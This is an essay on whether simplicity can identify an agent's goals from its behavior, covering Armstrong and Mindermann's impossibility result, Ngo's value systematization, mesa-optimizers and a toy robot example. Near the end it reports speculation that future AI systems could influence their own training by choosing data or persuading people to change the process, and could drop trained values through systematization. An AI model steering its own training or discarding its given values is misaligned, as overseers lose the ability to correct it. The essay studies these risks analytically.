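Kokotajlo's broader objection is that the argument would work equally well against physics. The laws of the universe, L, applied to its initial conditions, C, produce the whole sequence of events, E, so L(C) = E. One degenerate explanation starts from an empty void and has a single law, that E happens. Another puts all of E into the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Both can use the shortest program for E, so both are nearly as short as the shortest explanation. The true laws are also complicated, contain more information than E and remain partly undiscovered. By the same reasoning, Occam's razor could not find the laws of nature, and Kokotajlo doubts that many philosophers of science would accept that conclusion on these grounds.

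A physicist who wants to predict E can use any pair that generates it, but a helper needs the reward function itself. Kokotajlo answers that scientists also ask what would have happened if things had been different. His example is whether anyone would have launched nuclear weapons if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. If the only law is that E happens, changing the initial conditions would not change what happens, so posting the codes looks harmless.

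Rohin Shah agreed that choosing laws and initial conditions only by length and accuracy would probably not give reliable answers to such questions. If it did, he would expect the reason to be that physics actually runs on simple laws that don't depend on the initial state. But he would be astonished if people actually had a reward function in their heads that drove their behavior. If Shah is right about people, the simplest way to predict someone does not involve planners and rewards, and the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is false.

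Another commenter pointed out that physicists have more informative data. The laws of physics turn each state of the world into the next, so a single history contains a great many examples of their inputs and outputs. A planner turns a reward function into a whole policy, and an observer sees only one policy and never sees the reward function. To learn the exerciser's planner the way physicists learn laws, we would have to watch the same planner operate on different reward functions. This is a good reason to expect simplicity to work better in physics, but it doesn't exclude every degenerate law. A law could still be a lookup table that maps each state in the recorded history to the state that followed it.

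Kokotajlo also objects that anyone can alter any theory in two ways that cancel out, so if the negated pair defeated Occam's razor, similar tricks would defeat it everywhere. Armstrong replies that Occam's razor does work elsewhere, which shows that inferring goals is different. A physicist with unlimited data and computing power could predict what happens, even in experiments nobody has run. But someone who could predict everything a person would do would still have to decide what that person wants. Armstrong's argument is stronger, because a physicist can ignore changes that cancel out, but someone trying to help a person can't.

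### The information in biases

Armstrong defends the conjecture mainly by arguing that the intended pair also determines which acts are mistakes. Any pair yields a bias function, which gives the person's regret in every state. This function is constant for the three standard degenerate pairs but complicated for the intended pair, since it has to count anchoring as a bias but not a willingness to pay more for better-tasting chocolate.

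Armstrong compares two compressed files. One unpacks into a picture and perhaps a small blank second picture. The other unpacks into the same picture along with a large and detailed second one. If the detailed picture is at least slightly independent of the shared one, the file that contains both must be larger. The shared picture stands for the policy and the detailed one for the biases. With B for the bias function, and leaving out small constants, the argument is:

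K(p, R) ≥ K(π, B) = K(π) + K(B | π).

Here K(B | π) is the number of extra bits needed to output the biases, given the shortest program for the policy. The intended pair is at least that many bits longer than the shortest program for the policy.

Kokotajlo objects that the argument assumes its conclusion. Under his hypothesis, the shortest program for the policy already contains the intended planner and reward function, so a short instruction could extract them and compute the biases, and K(B | π) would be close to zero. Armstrong concedes that a simple route from the policy to the biases might exist, but says that this claim needs support and that the failure to find such a route so far is evidence against it. They therefore disagree about the size of K(B | π), which nobody knows how to measure.

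Armstrong later restated the argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* as the claim that biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, illustrates this with a person who is bidding for chocolate and prefers either milk or dark. The announcer mentions a random number before the sale, and the person bids more when the number is high. This may be anchoring bias, or the person may enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. The announcer also describes milk chocolate as sweet and dark chocolate as sour. If "sweet" raises bids and "sour" lowers them, someone who prefers dark chocolate can bid exactly like someone who prefers milk. The words may also change how much the person enjoys the chocolate, in which case their effect is on preference and is not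 a bias. Armstrong counts six combinations of bias and preference that produce identical bids.

Picking one of six equally likely combinations takes about 2.6 bits. The instruction "take the shortest" also picks one, and it takes the same few bits however many candidates there are. The example therefore shows that several pairs fit one policy, which Kokotajlo never denied, but the genuine pair could still be the shortest. Armstrong goes further and says that full rationality will always be a simpler explanation than a mixture of biases and preferences. Proposition 7 doesn't establish this, since it allows the fully rational pair to be up to c bits longer.

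### What a lead of a few bits is worth

Armstrong and Mindermann call two pairs comparable in complexity if their lengths differ by at most c bits. Such pairs can still differ greatly in probability, because a ten-bit difference means odds of 1,024 to 1. If the intended pair is ten bits shorter than each of three degenerate pairs, it has 99.7 percent of the four pairs' combined probability.

Armstrong thinks two bits of information could rule out the three standard rivals, so they don't worry him much. But he expects other pairs, almost as degenerate, to take their place. Ruling those out would take more information, and by the end someone would have more or less specified the intended pair by hand. Shah argues that if N decompositions are about as long as the correct one, and correctness has no special connection to simplicity, the correct one has about a 1 in N chance of being the shortest.

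The number of rivals matters even if the intended pair is the shortest. Against 1,024 rivals that are each ten bits longer, its share of the probability falls to 50 percent, and against a million it falls to about 0.1 percent. Kokotajlo answers that a near-copy of a theory, made by adding a twist, is similar in length but still longer, so a search by length finds the original first. His answer also holds for probability. A twist that takes k bits to write multiplies the weight by 2^-k, and if no twist's code is the beginning of another's, these factors add up to at most 1 across all possible twists. All the twisted versions together then get no more weight than the original. Short pairs that aren't modifications of the intended one are a more serious threat, and nobody has counted them.

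Further observation would not change the ten-bit lead, since all these pairs predict the same behavior.

Another reasonable language can reverse it. Suppose a language treats any program that generates a policy as an indifferent planner with zero reward by default, and requires a 20-bit header to output a separate planner and reward function. If the instruction to apply the planner to the reward function takes 5 bits, the intended pair is 15 bits longer than the degenerate one, and the odds are about 33,000 to 1 against it. This language isn't tailored to a particular person, and every conversion between pairs could still be short.

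A one-bit difference in length can determine whether a helper does what the person wants or the opposite. Suppose the intended pair is one bit shorter than the negated pair, so that the reward function is R with probability 2/3 and −R with probability 1/3. A helper that considers only these two and maximizes expected reward will maximize (2/3)R − (1/3)R = R/3, which leads to the same actions as R, the reward function the person wants maximized. If the notation makes the negated pair one bit shorter instead, the helper will minimize R.

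Kokotajlo's central claim still stands, because neither the proofs nor the qualitative arguments show that the intended pair is longer than the shortest one. Later researchers sometimes overlook this. Schwarzer and colleagues, for example, cite Armstrong and Mindermann's paper as showing that simplicity biases are insufficient in general, but for the degenerate pairs that conclusion still depends on Conjecture 9. Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest also stands, as does their result about negation. So even if the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true in one language, its truth may depend on a few bits of notation.

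### Statements as evidence

A later commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that an observer has more evidence than this debate assumes. People say that if they were more rational, they would be exercising instead of watching television. Such a statement separates what the person wants from the mistakes they make, and it seems to contradict the claim that they want nothing. Physicists have no equivalent testimony about where nature's laws end and its initial conditions begin. The commenter accepted the impossibility result for a mind drawn at random from all possible minds, but argued that for an alien from our own universe we could also use what we know about how such creatures probably evolved.

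Armstrong replied that such statements are also actions, so the observer still has to decide whether they are true. An indifferent planner outputs the sentence about exercise in the same way that it outputs watching television all evening.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, extends this reply to everything people have written about themselves, including psychology papers and fiction. One of the simplest explanations of this text is still that people are fully rational and write for effect, like a dishonest politician giving a speech. Sincere statements need interpretation too. Armstrong quotes Herodotus as saying that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. Before treating this as evidence about human preferences, a sensible reader would want to know whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had experienced and how war has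 changed since. Answering those questions already requires some idea of what people tend to believe and want.

Looking inside the agent might provide evidence that its behavior doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls a bet from a confident opponent, Bob. She may want his money and think her cards will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that his cards are better. The two reward functions are exact negatives. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which explanation is right, because one version estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behavior. But this works only if the parts labeled "cards" and "Bob's behavior" really represent those things. Nobody has labeled the parts of a human brain, so an observer would first have to work out what each one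 represents.

### Preferences as a stance

Some of this disagreement comes from different views of what a preference is. Veedrac, a commenter, objected that the result about negation concerns mathematical functions, so simplicity might still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who pursues bad outcomes with perfectly reversed competence. Armstrong responded in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that a person's having certain preferences is an interpretation someone adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the world.

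The idea builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which is to treat an object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. A person can take this stance toward a chess program without settling whether it really wants to win, because the aim is prediction. Armstrong's preference stance instead aims to find out what an agent wants in order to satisfy those wants, and it allows the agent to be irrational.

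If preferences are interpretations, we need to explain why people so often agree about them. Armstrong's explanation is that evolution gave humans shared machinery for empathy, which makes some interpretations easy for us. People who had this machinery but no physics found an angry Thor a simple explanation of lightning. For a program without the machinery, Thor would be far more complex than the equations of electromagnetism. Empathy works like a built-in part of the description language, so the intended pair may be much shorter in a language that includes it than in one that doesn't. That would explain why Conjecture 9 can seem implausible to a human reader.

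Veedrac was not persuaded and offered temperature as a counterexample. We can give higher numbers to hotter objects or to colder ones, and neither scale is simpler, yet some objects are objectively hotter than others. In the same way, R and −R could be two notations for one real preference. The analogy does show that an ambiguous number can represent something real. But we can identify the hotter of two objects by the direction of heat flow, and an observer would need something equivalent for preferences. Veedrac suggests that the difference between happiness and suffering could play this role. Armstrong denies that a generic outside observer would attribute any particular set of preferences to us, but he thinks it is enough that we can define our preferences using our own empathy and self-reflection.

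Kokotajlo's own doubts about Occam's razor lead him to a similar view. He expects better theories of the mind to divide it into many components, not just a planner and a reward. People would then have to debate which components an AI should be faithful to and which it should improve on, and that debate may depend on philosophical or subjective considerations that simplicity can't settle.

### Normative assumptions

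Armstrong and Mindermann use the term normative assumptions for beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior that observation alone cannot supply. They infer that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about each other's wants and mistakes even though the impossibility result applies to them too. Armstrong's examples include the assumptions that anchoring in a particular scenario is a bias and that people are at least weakly rational. The known rewards in Schwarzer and colleagues' training examples play the same role.

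A commenter on an earlier post proposed a set of such assumptions that can be written as a score. A pair scores well if it predicts behavior, if both its parts are simple, and if the reward function gives more to actions people take than to actions they don't. The last condition assumes that people mostly do what they want. Suppose someone wants to exercise on four occasions, exercises on three, and watches television on the other. If the reward function gives 1 for exercise and 0 for television, the actions taken earn 3 and the rejected alternatives earn 1, a difference of 2. For the negated reward function the difference is −2, so the condition excludes it. But for the original exerciser, who gives in every evening, the difference is 0 for both reward functions. The condition helps only with people who do what they want more often than not.

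It is still unclear how many such assumptions an AI would need. Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labeled examples of preferences, beliefs and biases are enough for the AI to work out the rest. Once it has a basic idea of what a preference is, it can read psychology papers as information about people, not just as more behavior. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for this to work. Armstrong notes that anchoring closely resembles a taste, and that the moral preference for purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust. An AI trained on a few examples might then draw the boundaries between preferences and biases in the wrong places, and making it more intelligent would not correct them.

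Comparing what people do with what they approve of might reduce the number of labels needed. Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, observes that people discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences. The comparison assumes that wants stay the same between acting and approving while biases change, so any difference between the two must come from bias. The exerciser who watches television every evening but approves of evening exercise would then count as having a lapse of willpower. Martin expects that this method would still need some explicit labels for what counts as a bias.

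## What an agent does when it compresses its own rules into a goal

An agent that simplifies its own values can change its behavior to fit a shorter account, while an observer looking for the shortest account has to explain all of the behavior as it is. For example, someone who notices that most of their habits are good for their health may come to see health as the point of all of them, and give up the few that don't help.

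### Value systematization

In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes how an agent comes to treat its earlier values as cases of simpler, broader ones, and compares this to progress in science. Newtonian mechanics became a special case of general relativity, and evolutionary theory explained many separate facts about animals in terms of traits that increase fitness. Ngo's clearest example involving values is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start out with roughly the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximizing welfare. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake may then conclude that it matters only as a means, and start lying whenever a lie is useful.

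A scientific theory has to balance simplicity against fit with the data. An agent systematizing its values has to balance simplicity against preserving its existing values and goals, a tendency Ngo calls conservatism. Utilitarianism requires giving up many existing values, so it appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. Someone with many separate worries about harm to nature gives up less when they come to think of themselves as an environmentalist. In some areas, such as taste in food, people hardly systematize at all, and few feel any urge to derive their preferences from a general principle.

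When an agent replaces several rules with a broader value, that value can be a more general rule rather than an outcome goal. *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization* gives the example of replacing "don't steal" and "don't cheat on your spouse" with "don't harm other people." The new value could be a goal of minimizing harm in the world, or it could be a rule about the agent's own actions. A commenter on Ngo's post illustrates the difference with a deontologist, someone who judges acts by rules and not by their results. A deontologist won't tell one lie now for a 10 percent chance of avoiding twenty lies later. Someone whose goal was to minimize lying would tell it, since it prevents two others on average.

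### Gradient descent and reflection

Ngo describes two ways an AI system's values could become systematized. One is gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights slightly to reduce its errors. Networks trained this way tend toward simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency with penalties such as weight decay, which keeps the weights small. If one broad value can produce the same behavior as several narrow ones, training might gradually replace the narrow ones with it, even if the network never reasons about its values.

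Gradient descent is also a source of conservatism because each change it makes is small. But Ngo doubts that the distance between old and new weights is a good measure of how conservative a change is. Systematization could preserve most of a network's goals and still change which are ends and which are means. A better measure would be based on which circuits caused a given output, but nobody has developed one yet.

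The other way is through the agent's own reflection. A model might reason about how to trade off its goals in an unfamiliar situation, and later training might build the conclusion into its weights. It might also deliberately work out which new values would best systematize its old ones, intending for training to make the change permanent. In both cases, a preference for simplicity could enter through the reasoning. Ngo imagines a training setup that rewards a model for accurately describing its intentions before it acts. Such a model may come to favor intentions it can describe and justify quickly.

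A reply to *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization* suggests how this might work in people. Someone notices that they feel bad when other people suffer, and when some animals suffer but not others. They sum this up, inaccurately, as not liking it when other beings feel bad. If they repeat the summary often enough, it may become true, and they may start to feel bad about injured shrimp, which never used to bother them. A commenter on Ngo's post argues instead that such a summary only describes a person's values, and that the real values remain underneath and acting against them will feel wrong. Each account probably fits some people, but neither comes with an experiment that would show which is more common.

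There is little evidence about reflection in current models. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own standing instructions. Some soon settled on short lists of values, while others kept revising. However, the study measured only what the instructions contained, not how the models behaved.

### A search procedure as a compressed policy

An agent can use an outcome goal only if it can work out how to reach outcomes. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a preference for simplicity can lead training to produce this ability. They call a system an optimizer if it searches possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it, and they call a trained network that does this a mesa-optimizer.

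One argument is that a search procedure can be a highly compressed version of the policy it produces. Suppose training rewards a program for getting through one long and complicated maze. The program could store every turn, which takes many bits, or it could contain a general method for finding paths through mazes, which takes few bits however long the maze is. If training strongly favors short programs, it may therefore find one that can solve any maze, even though the program only needed to solve one. This doesn't work for every task. For example, a search procedure would save nothing in tic-tac-toe, because simple rules are enough to play it perfectly.

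Variety strengthens the argument. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, one for each time the search for a good policy cuts the remaining possibilities in half. Suppose training can supply P bits in total and has to deal with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building a program that can do x bits of search for itself uses up f(x) of the P bits. Each situation then receives

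(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits of optimization. Training has to divide what remains of its budget among all N situations, whereas the program can apply all of its own search to whichever situation it is in.

Suppose, for illustration, that f(x) = 50x. With ten kinds of situation, each bit of search adds 1 bit of performance in every situation but removes 5 bits of tuning, so the best program does no search. With a hundred, each bit of search removes only half a bit of tuning, so the best program searches as much as it can. Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model with questionable assumptions, one of which is that the situations have nothing in common. If the situations had a lot in common, a few shared rules might cover them all.

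The argument is also weaker if search takes a lot of computation. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that search takes up computing power and memory that a program with fixed resources could use for a better policy. It also argues that modern training doesn't favor short descriptions strongly enough to make up for this. Hubinger and colleagues partly agree, since they expect penalties on running time to work against mesa-optimizers. Description length also may not be the right measure of what training favors. One argument is that simple behaviors correspond to more of a network's possible weight settings, so training is more likely to land on them. Another is that training favors functions that are small in a certain mathematical sense, which need not have short descriptions.

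Even if training did favor short descriptions, the preference would apply to the whole program, not to the goal alone. A program with a 980-bit search procedure and a 20-bit goal is shorter than one with a 1,000-bit search procedure and a 7-bit goal, so training that favored the shorter program would select the more complicated goal. Ngo similarly suggests that simpler values may require an agent to represent more complex strategies. A utilitarian, for example, has a short goal but must work out a great deal to act on it. It is therefore unclear how much simpler systematization makes the agent overall, and Ngo thinks that answering this will take a more sophisticated notion of simplicity.

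### An illustration with a robot

Suppose a robot moves around a floor divided into 100 cells, ten rows of ten, and in each cell it can go north, south, east or west. Specifying one of four moves takes 2 bits, so a table with a rule for every cell takes 200 bits. The walls sometimes move, and each layout needs its own table. In every layout, the rules happen to lead to cell 37.

The robot could instead use a planner, a 1,000-bit program that takes a layout and a target cell and works out the moves. Specifying the target as one of a hundred cells takes another 7 bits. The robot sees the current layout through its sensors, so neither method needs to store it.

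| Number of layouts | Rule tables | Planner and target | Target, if the robot already has a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 bits | 1,007 bits | 7 bits |
| 5 | 1,000 bits | 1,007 bits | 7 bits |
| 6 | 1,200 bits | 1,007 bits | 7 bits |
| 20 | 4,000 bits | 1,007 bits | 7 bits |

The rules are shorter for up to five layouts, after which the planner and target are shorter. The planner and target would also be shorter for a single layout if it were large enough. With 1,000 cells, one table would take 2,000 bits, while the planner and a target would take 1,010.

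The last column is very different because a robot that already has a planner saves 193 bits in the first layout. It might have a planner to predict where people in the building will walk. Hubinger and colleagues similarly suggest that a system that can reason about how humans pursue their aims can probably reuse the same machinery to pursue its own. This also fits Ngo's claim that the simplicity of a value depends on the concepts an agent already uses. An agent with a rich picture of the world and a general ability to plan could need very few extra bits to represent outcome goals, even if an agent that had to build everything from nothing would need many.

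But the saving does not show that the robot wants to be in cell 37. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction of the action reward works for the robot as well as for a person. Consider these two reward functions:

- R₃₇ pays 1 for reaching cell 37, and pays more the sooner the robot arrives.
- R_π pays 1 for each move that planning a route to cell 37 would give, and 0 for any other move.

R_π is only slightly longer than R₃₇ because it consists of the same target and planner inside a wrapper. If the wrapper takes 5 bits, R_π is 12 bits long for a robot that already has a planner. R₃₇ saves 193 of the 200 bits in the rule table, and R_π saves 188. Compressing the rules therefore produces a search procedure but doesn't determine the robot's goal. The goal might be to reach a place, or it might be to make certain moves, with the place used only as a convenient way of calculating them.

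The remaining 5 bits favor R₃₇ by 32 to 1 under a simplicity prior. This lead means little for an outside observer, since another reasonable language could reverse it. It means somewhat more for the robot, because the robot's design determines what it can represent in few bits. However, a design that stores a score for every move might make R_π shorter to represent than R₃₇, so the 5 bits reflect how the robot was built rather than a general advantage of outcome goals.

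Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about bottle caps. One can always say that a bottle cap's objective is to do exactly what it does, but this objective is neither interesting nor useful to know. They expect an optimizer to have a more meaningful objective because it selects its actions for their results. In a footnote, they describe this as an assumption and leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. Search might not be sufficient, since a robot that maximizes R_π also searches for a route to cell 37 to find out which moves to make.

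### Better planners and new shortcuts

Robots with R₃₇ and R_π make the same moves until someone improves the planner. Suppose the old planner wrongly treated a gap in one wall as too narrow to pass through, so it took the robot from cell 1 to cell 37 by a detour of 15 moves. The new planner finds a route of 9 moves through the gap. A robot with R₃₇ takes the new route because it arrives sooner.

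With R_π, it continues to take the detour. R_π pays 1 for each of the old moves, so the old route earns 15 in 15 moves, and no other route can earn more. Better planning only makes the robot more reliable at repeating what the old planner would have done. If p is the old planner and p′ is any planner that always finds the highest total reward, then

p′(R_π) = π = p(R₃₇), but p′(R₃₇) is a new policy.

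A new door can have the same effect, but only if R_π refers to the moves the robot made before the door opened. If R_π instead reruns the old planner on each new layout, and that planner recognizes doors, the robot will use the door too. Depending on how much of the old planner R_π includes, "keep doing what I was doing" can mean anything from repeating a fixed list of moves to keeping a fixed way of choosing them.

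A policy covers every situation the agent could face, but replacing the planner gives the agent a new policy that the old one doesn't determine. Anyone who plans to make an agent more capable therefore has a practical reason to care which reward function it has. If the robot has R₃₇, better planning changes its behavior in ways that no record of its past behavior would reveal, whereas if it has R_π, better planning changes almost nothing. Limits on memory, speed or training data might exclude the action reward, but its description length does not.

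### The price of exceptions

So far all the robot's rules have led to cell 37. Suppose that in one layout, five cells have rules that don't fit, such as a cell where the robot always turns away from the shortest route. Each exception takes 9 bits, 7 to name the cell and 2 to name the move. For a robot that already has a planner, the options are:

| What the robot stores | Length | Moves that change |
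|---|---|---|
| The full rule table | 200 bits | 0 |
| Cell 37 and the five exceptions | 52 bits | 0 |
| Cell 37 only | 7 bits | 5 |
| No target; always go north | about 0 bits | about 75 |

(The last row assumes that a quarter of the old moves went north anyway.)

Dropping the exceptions saves 45 bits and changes five moves. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the robot values its old behavior. Let λ be the number of bits it would spend to preserve one move, and suppose it minimizes

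length + λ × (number of moves that change).

The total is 52 with the exceptions and 7 + 5λ without them, so dropping them lowers the total only if λ is below 9. This λ is a crude version of Ngo's conservatism, and a small change in it can change what the robot does. A robot with λ = 10 keeps the exceptions and behaves exactly as before, even though it has compressed its rule table by almost three quarters, but one with λ = 8 drops them and starts doing something new in five places.

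If λ is below 0.1, the robot should drop its target as well, because this saves another 7 bits and changes only about 70 more moves. Simplicity alone would therefore leave the robot with no goal, and a commenter on Ngo's post similarly observes that the simplest values are no values. A pure outcome goal appears only in the middle of the range, where λ is high enough for the robot to keep its target but too low for it to keep the exceptions.

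An observer inferring the robot's goal cannot leave out the exceptions. A planner-reward pair that gets five of the robot's moves wrong is incompatible with its policy, so requiring compatibility amounts to setting λ to infinity. Omitting the exceptions would make the observer's hypothesis false, whereas omitting them when giving an agent a goal only produces a different agent. This is a large part of the difference between inferring an agent's goal and giving an agent one.

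Counting moves is a poor way to measure what the robot loses. The five exceptions take 45 bits to describe whether they are harmless quirks or what keeps the robot away from a stairwell. The robot also has to ask whether the exceptions are planning mistakes or things it wants, as an observer does about the person who watches television every evening. Dropping them is an improvement if they are mistakes and a loss if the robot wants them, but their length is the same in either case.

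Ngo describes a similar danger for an agent with N values. If it brings all but one of them under a single broader value, the last one becomes disproportionately complex, and simplicity then favors discarding it. A preference for simplicity can therefore broaden an agent's values, but it can also make them narrower or more specific, which Ngo calls value concretization. His other example is an AI that starts out valuing resources in general and then trains in environments where money is the only resource. Wanting money earns as much reward there as wanting resources, so if wanting money is simpler, the broader value may disappear.

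Nobody knows how conservative AI systems will be. Ngo expects early general-purpose AI systems to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks have more capacity and data than brains and so less need to compress. In a later post, *Coalitional agency*, he describes the balance as a bargain between the agent's higher-level goal of systematizing its other goals and those other goals, which resist changes that would undermine them. The outcome depends heavily on which goals gained influence early. In the robot example, the strength of each side would determine λ.

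Such a bargain matters only if the agent has some control over how it changes, and gradient descent updates a network without its consent. *Coalitional agency* replies that future systems might still influence their own training by creating or selecting the data, choosing which actions to explore, or persuading people to change the process. The post admits that the whole picture is speculative, including the assumption that goals inside an agent can act in their own interest. Without that assumption, λ depends on the training method, which doesn't distinguish the exceptions that matter from those that don't.

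### Inferring a goal from one's own past

An agent with no interest in simplifying its goal may still have to revise it if its picture of the world changes. *Coalitional agency* gives the example of a medieval believer whose first priority is getting their soul into heaven, and who then comes to think that there are no souls and no heaven. They could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps to avoiding torture while alive. If they kept it unchanged, they would have to act on ever more convoluted hypotheticals in which God exists after all, and retain much of their old picture of the world just to state the goal.

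One proposal is for an agent to adapt its goal by using inverse reinforcement learning on itself. For example, a diamond collector might believe something like ancient Greek physics and then learn quantum mechanics. Its old concept of a diamond would no longer correspond to anything in its new picture of the world. It could then look for a reward function, stated in terms of quantum mechanics, that would explain its past behavior. This should at least make it behave similarly in similar circumstances.

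The collector chose its past actions while it believed the old physics. If it sometimes picked up quartz, that may have been a mistake caused by its beliefs about crystals, or it may have wanted shiny stones of any kind. An explanation that treats the quartz as a mistake has to include the old beliefs, and how they related to the goal, in its planner. This moves the problem of translating "diamond" into the new physics from the reward function to the planner, where it is no easier to solve.

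The collector has some advantages over an outside observer. It may remember its reasoning or be able to read its own code, and anyone who knows an agent's planner can learn a good deal about its reward from its behavior. But the old planner worked with rewards for things like diamonds. It cannot take a reward function about quantum states as input until someone has translated between diamonds and quantum states, which is what the collector was trying to do.

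The degenerate pairs remain even when an agent interprets its own behavior. Suppose the collector's explanation is that it wanted to make exactly the movements it made. This fits the record perfectly and translates easily into any physics that can describe the movements. A collector that preferred the explanation that was easiest to translate might therefore give up diamonds and come to value its own habits. The proposal works best as a form of conservatism, because it gives the agent a reason to stay close to its past behavior. The agent still has to decide which parts of that behavior expressed what it wanted.

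### Whether rules need a broader value

Some commenters on Ngo's post doubt that an agent would have any reason to replace its values. One asks why an agent that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value W, even if W generates all three. The agent might use W for quick calculations, but it would keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. It would replace them with W only if it had a desire for systematic values strong enough to override the values it already has.

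This commenter has a simpler explanation for what looks like systematization. People think about the world at several levels, such as individuals, groups and countries, and translate their values from one level to another. For example, someone who cares about Alice and Bob and has to think about national policy may start trying to improve the economy. Ideally this remains a means of helping Alice and Bob, but people who spend a lot of time thinking at the higher level can forget the original purpose, and then their values drift.

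Ngo agrees that this happens but thinks another process matters more. Learning a broader concept can show that an earlier one never made complete sense. Before Darwin, people could see that animals were well fitted to their surroundings, but the idea was vague and mixed up with theology. Similarly, someone with two rules may have no defined way to choose between them when they conflict, and may not know exactly what counts as lying. A broader value can answer these questions. Ngo therefore claims that agents will systematize their values insofar as they value simplicity, and also insofar as their concepts are incomplete and they want their preferences to be well defined in a wide range of situations.

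The commenter replies that people with conflicting rules still choose something, so their preferences must already be defined. Each rule can be turned into a utility function, a score for how good each option is. A rule makes some actions likely and others unlikely, and inverting the formula for noisy rationality converts these probabilities into scores. With β = 1, the score of an action is the logarithm of its probability. If a person exercises on 95 percent of mornings and watches television on the rest, exercise scores about 3 higher than television. Someone with two rules then maximizes the sum of the two scores.

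The conversion is valid, but it doesn't show that the person has an outcome goal. It scores actions by how often the person takes them, which makes it a graded version of the action reward. The scores would fit equally well if the person never considered results. Ngo objects that deontologists explicitly reject maximizing utility. Ngo is right about how they reason, but the commenter claims only that their behavior fits the formula.

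Ngo's other objection is stronger. Conflicts between rules are rare, and how the sum resolves them depends on details of the scores that hardly matter otherwise. Suppose someone's rule against lying gives lies a probability of 1 in 1,000, and their rule against betraying friends gives betrayals the same probability. If telling the truth would betray a friend, the scores are tied. If the rule against lying had instead given lies a probability of 1 in 10,000, the person would favor telling the truth by 10 to 1. In ordinary life both versions of the rule produce someone who almost never lies, and it would take thousands of occasions to tell them apart. The sum therefore resolves the conflict using a number that the person's earlier behavior did not precisely determine.

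An agent doesn't necessarily need a broader value to resolve conflicts between its rules, because it could handle them one at a time. Another commenter suggests simply adding that rule X takes priority over rule Y in a given situation. The chess player Josh Waitzkin describes expertise in a similar way, with principles acquiring more and more exceptions until the strongest players hold none of them rigidly. A further commenter replies that chess does have one correct systematization, which is to win the game. Moral rules may have no equivalent goal.

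The number of bits needed to describe special cases depends on how regular the conflicts between rules are. Ten rules can conflict in 45 pairs, but a fixed ranking of the ten settles every conflict and takes only about 22 bits to write down. If a ranking gave acceptable answers, a simplicity prior would favor it over most broader values, and the agent would never need an outcome goal. Ngo's trolley problem example suggests that a ranking often fails. Many people would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, but would not push someone onto the tracks to stop it. Neither ranking of "save lives" and "don't kill" gives both answers, because putting "save lives" first permits both actions and putting "don't kill" first forbids both.

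An agent could add an exception to its rules that allows pulling the lever in the trolley problem and forbids pushing someone. But many people who draw this distinction also believe that it makes no moral difference whether someone acts with a lever or with their own hands, so the exception contradicts another of their judgments. They could add another exception, change one of their judgments, or look for a principle that explains most of them. Exceptions preserve more of the old judgments but don't cover the next unfamiliar case. A broader principle applies to that case, though the judgments that led the agent to adopt the principle may not support what it implies there.

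## Constraints that let an outcome goal beat a list of rules

Based on description length alone, the robot could compress its rule table into a place to reach, a score for making its old moves, or no goal at all. Researchers have tried four constraints that might favor the place: fixing a competent planner in advance, letting reward depend only on states of the world, penalizing complexity in the reward function, and comparing explanations with and without a goal. They designed most of these constraints for an observer. An agent compressing its own rules may satisfy a constraint without trying, or have no reason to respect it.

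### A competent planner

Suppose an observer accepts only the planner p*, which always finds the policy with the highest total reward. This rules out the indifferent planner, which ignores rewards, and the anti-greedy planner, which seeks low rewards. It also rules out the negated pair, because −p* finds the policy with the lowest total reward.

The action reward survives. As with the robot, better planning only repeats the old choices, so p*(R_π) = π.

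Zero reward is not ruled out automatically, because every policy earns 0 and the exerciser's routine therefore ties for best. Whether this matters depends on how the planner breaks ties. If it picks at random among the four possible days, the chance that it produces the exerciser's day thirty times running is about one in 10^18, so the behavior refutes the pair. If it may break ties in favor of whatever the person does, it is equivalent to the indifferent planner. Ngo considers excluding goals that leave an agent indifferent too often, since a highly capable AI system is unlikely to be indifferent about the effects of most of its actions.

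The drawback of this constraint is that it makes every mistake look like a preference. A perfect planner who valued exercise more than television would exercise in the evening, so a person who watches television must prefer it. The robot's detour causes the same problem. A perfect planner with R₃₇ would have gone through the gap in the wall, so (p*, R₃₇) no longer fits the robot's moves, while (p*, R_π) still does. Assuming competence can therefore exclude a bad planner's real outcome goal and keep the disguised list of rules.

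The robot is better placed than the observer because it will run any goal it adopts through its existing planner, flaws included, so it doesn't have to assume that the planner is perfect. With that planner, R₃₇ reproduces the detour. The negated goal −R₃₇ would send the robot away from cell 37, so it could not summarize the old rules. But R_π also reproduces the old moves, and holding the planner fixed gives the robot no reason to prefer R₃₇ or R_π.

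### Rewards that depend only on states

The action reward depends on the agent's acts, whereas an outcome goal depends on conditions of the world. Requiring reward to depend only on the state therefore seems a natural way to exclude the action reward.

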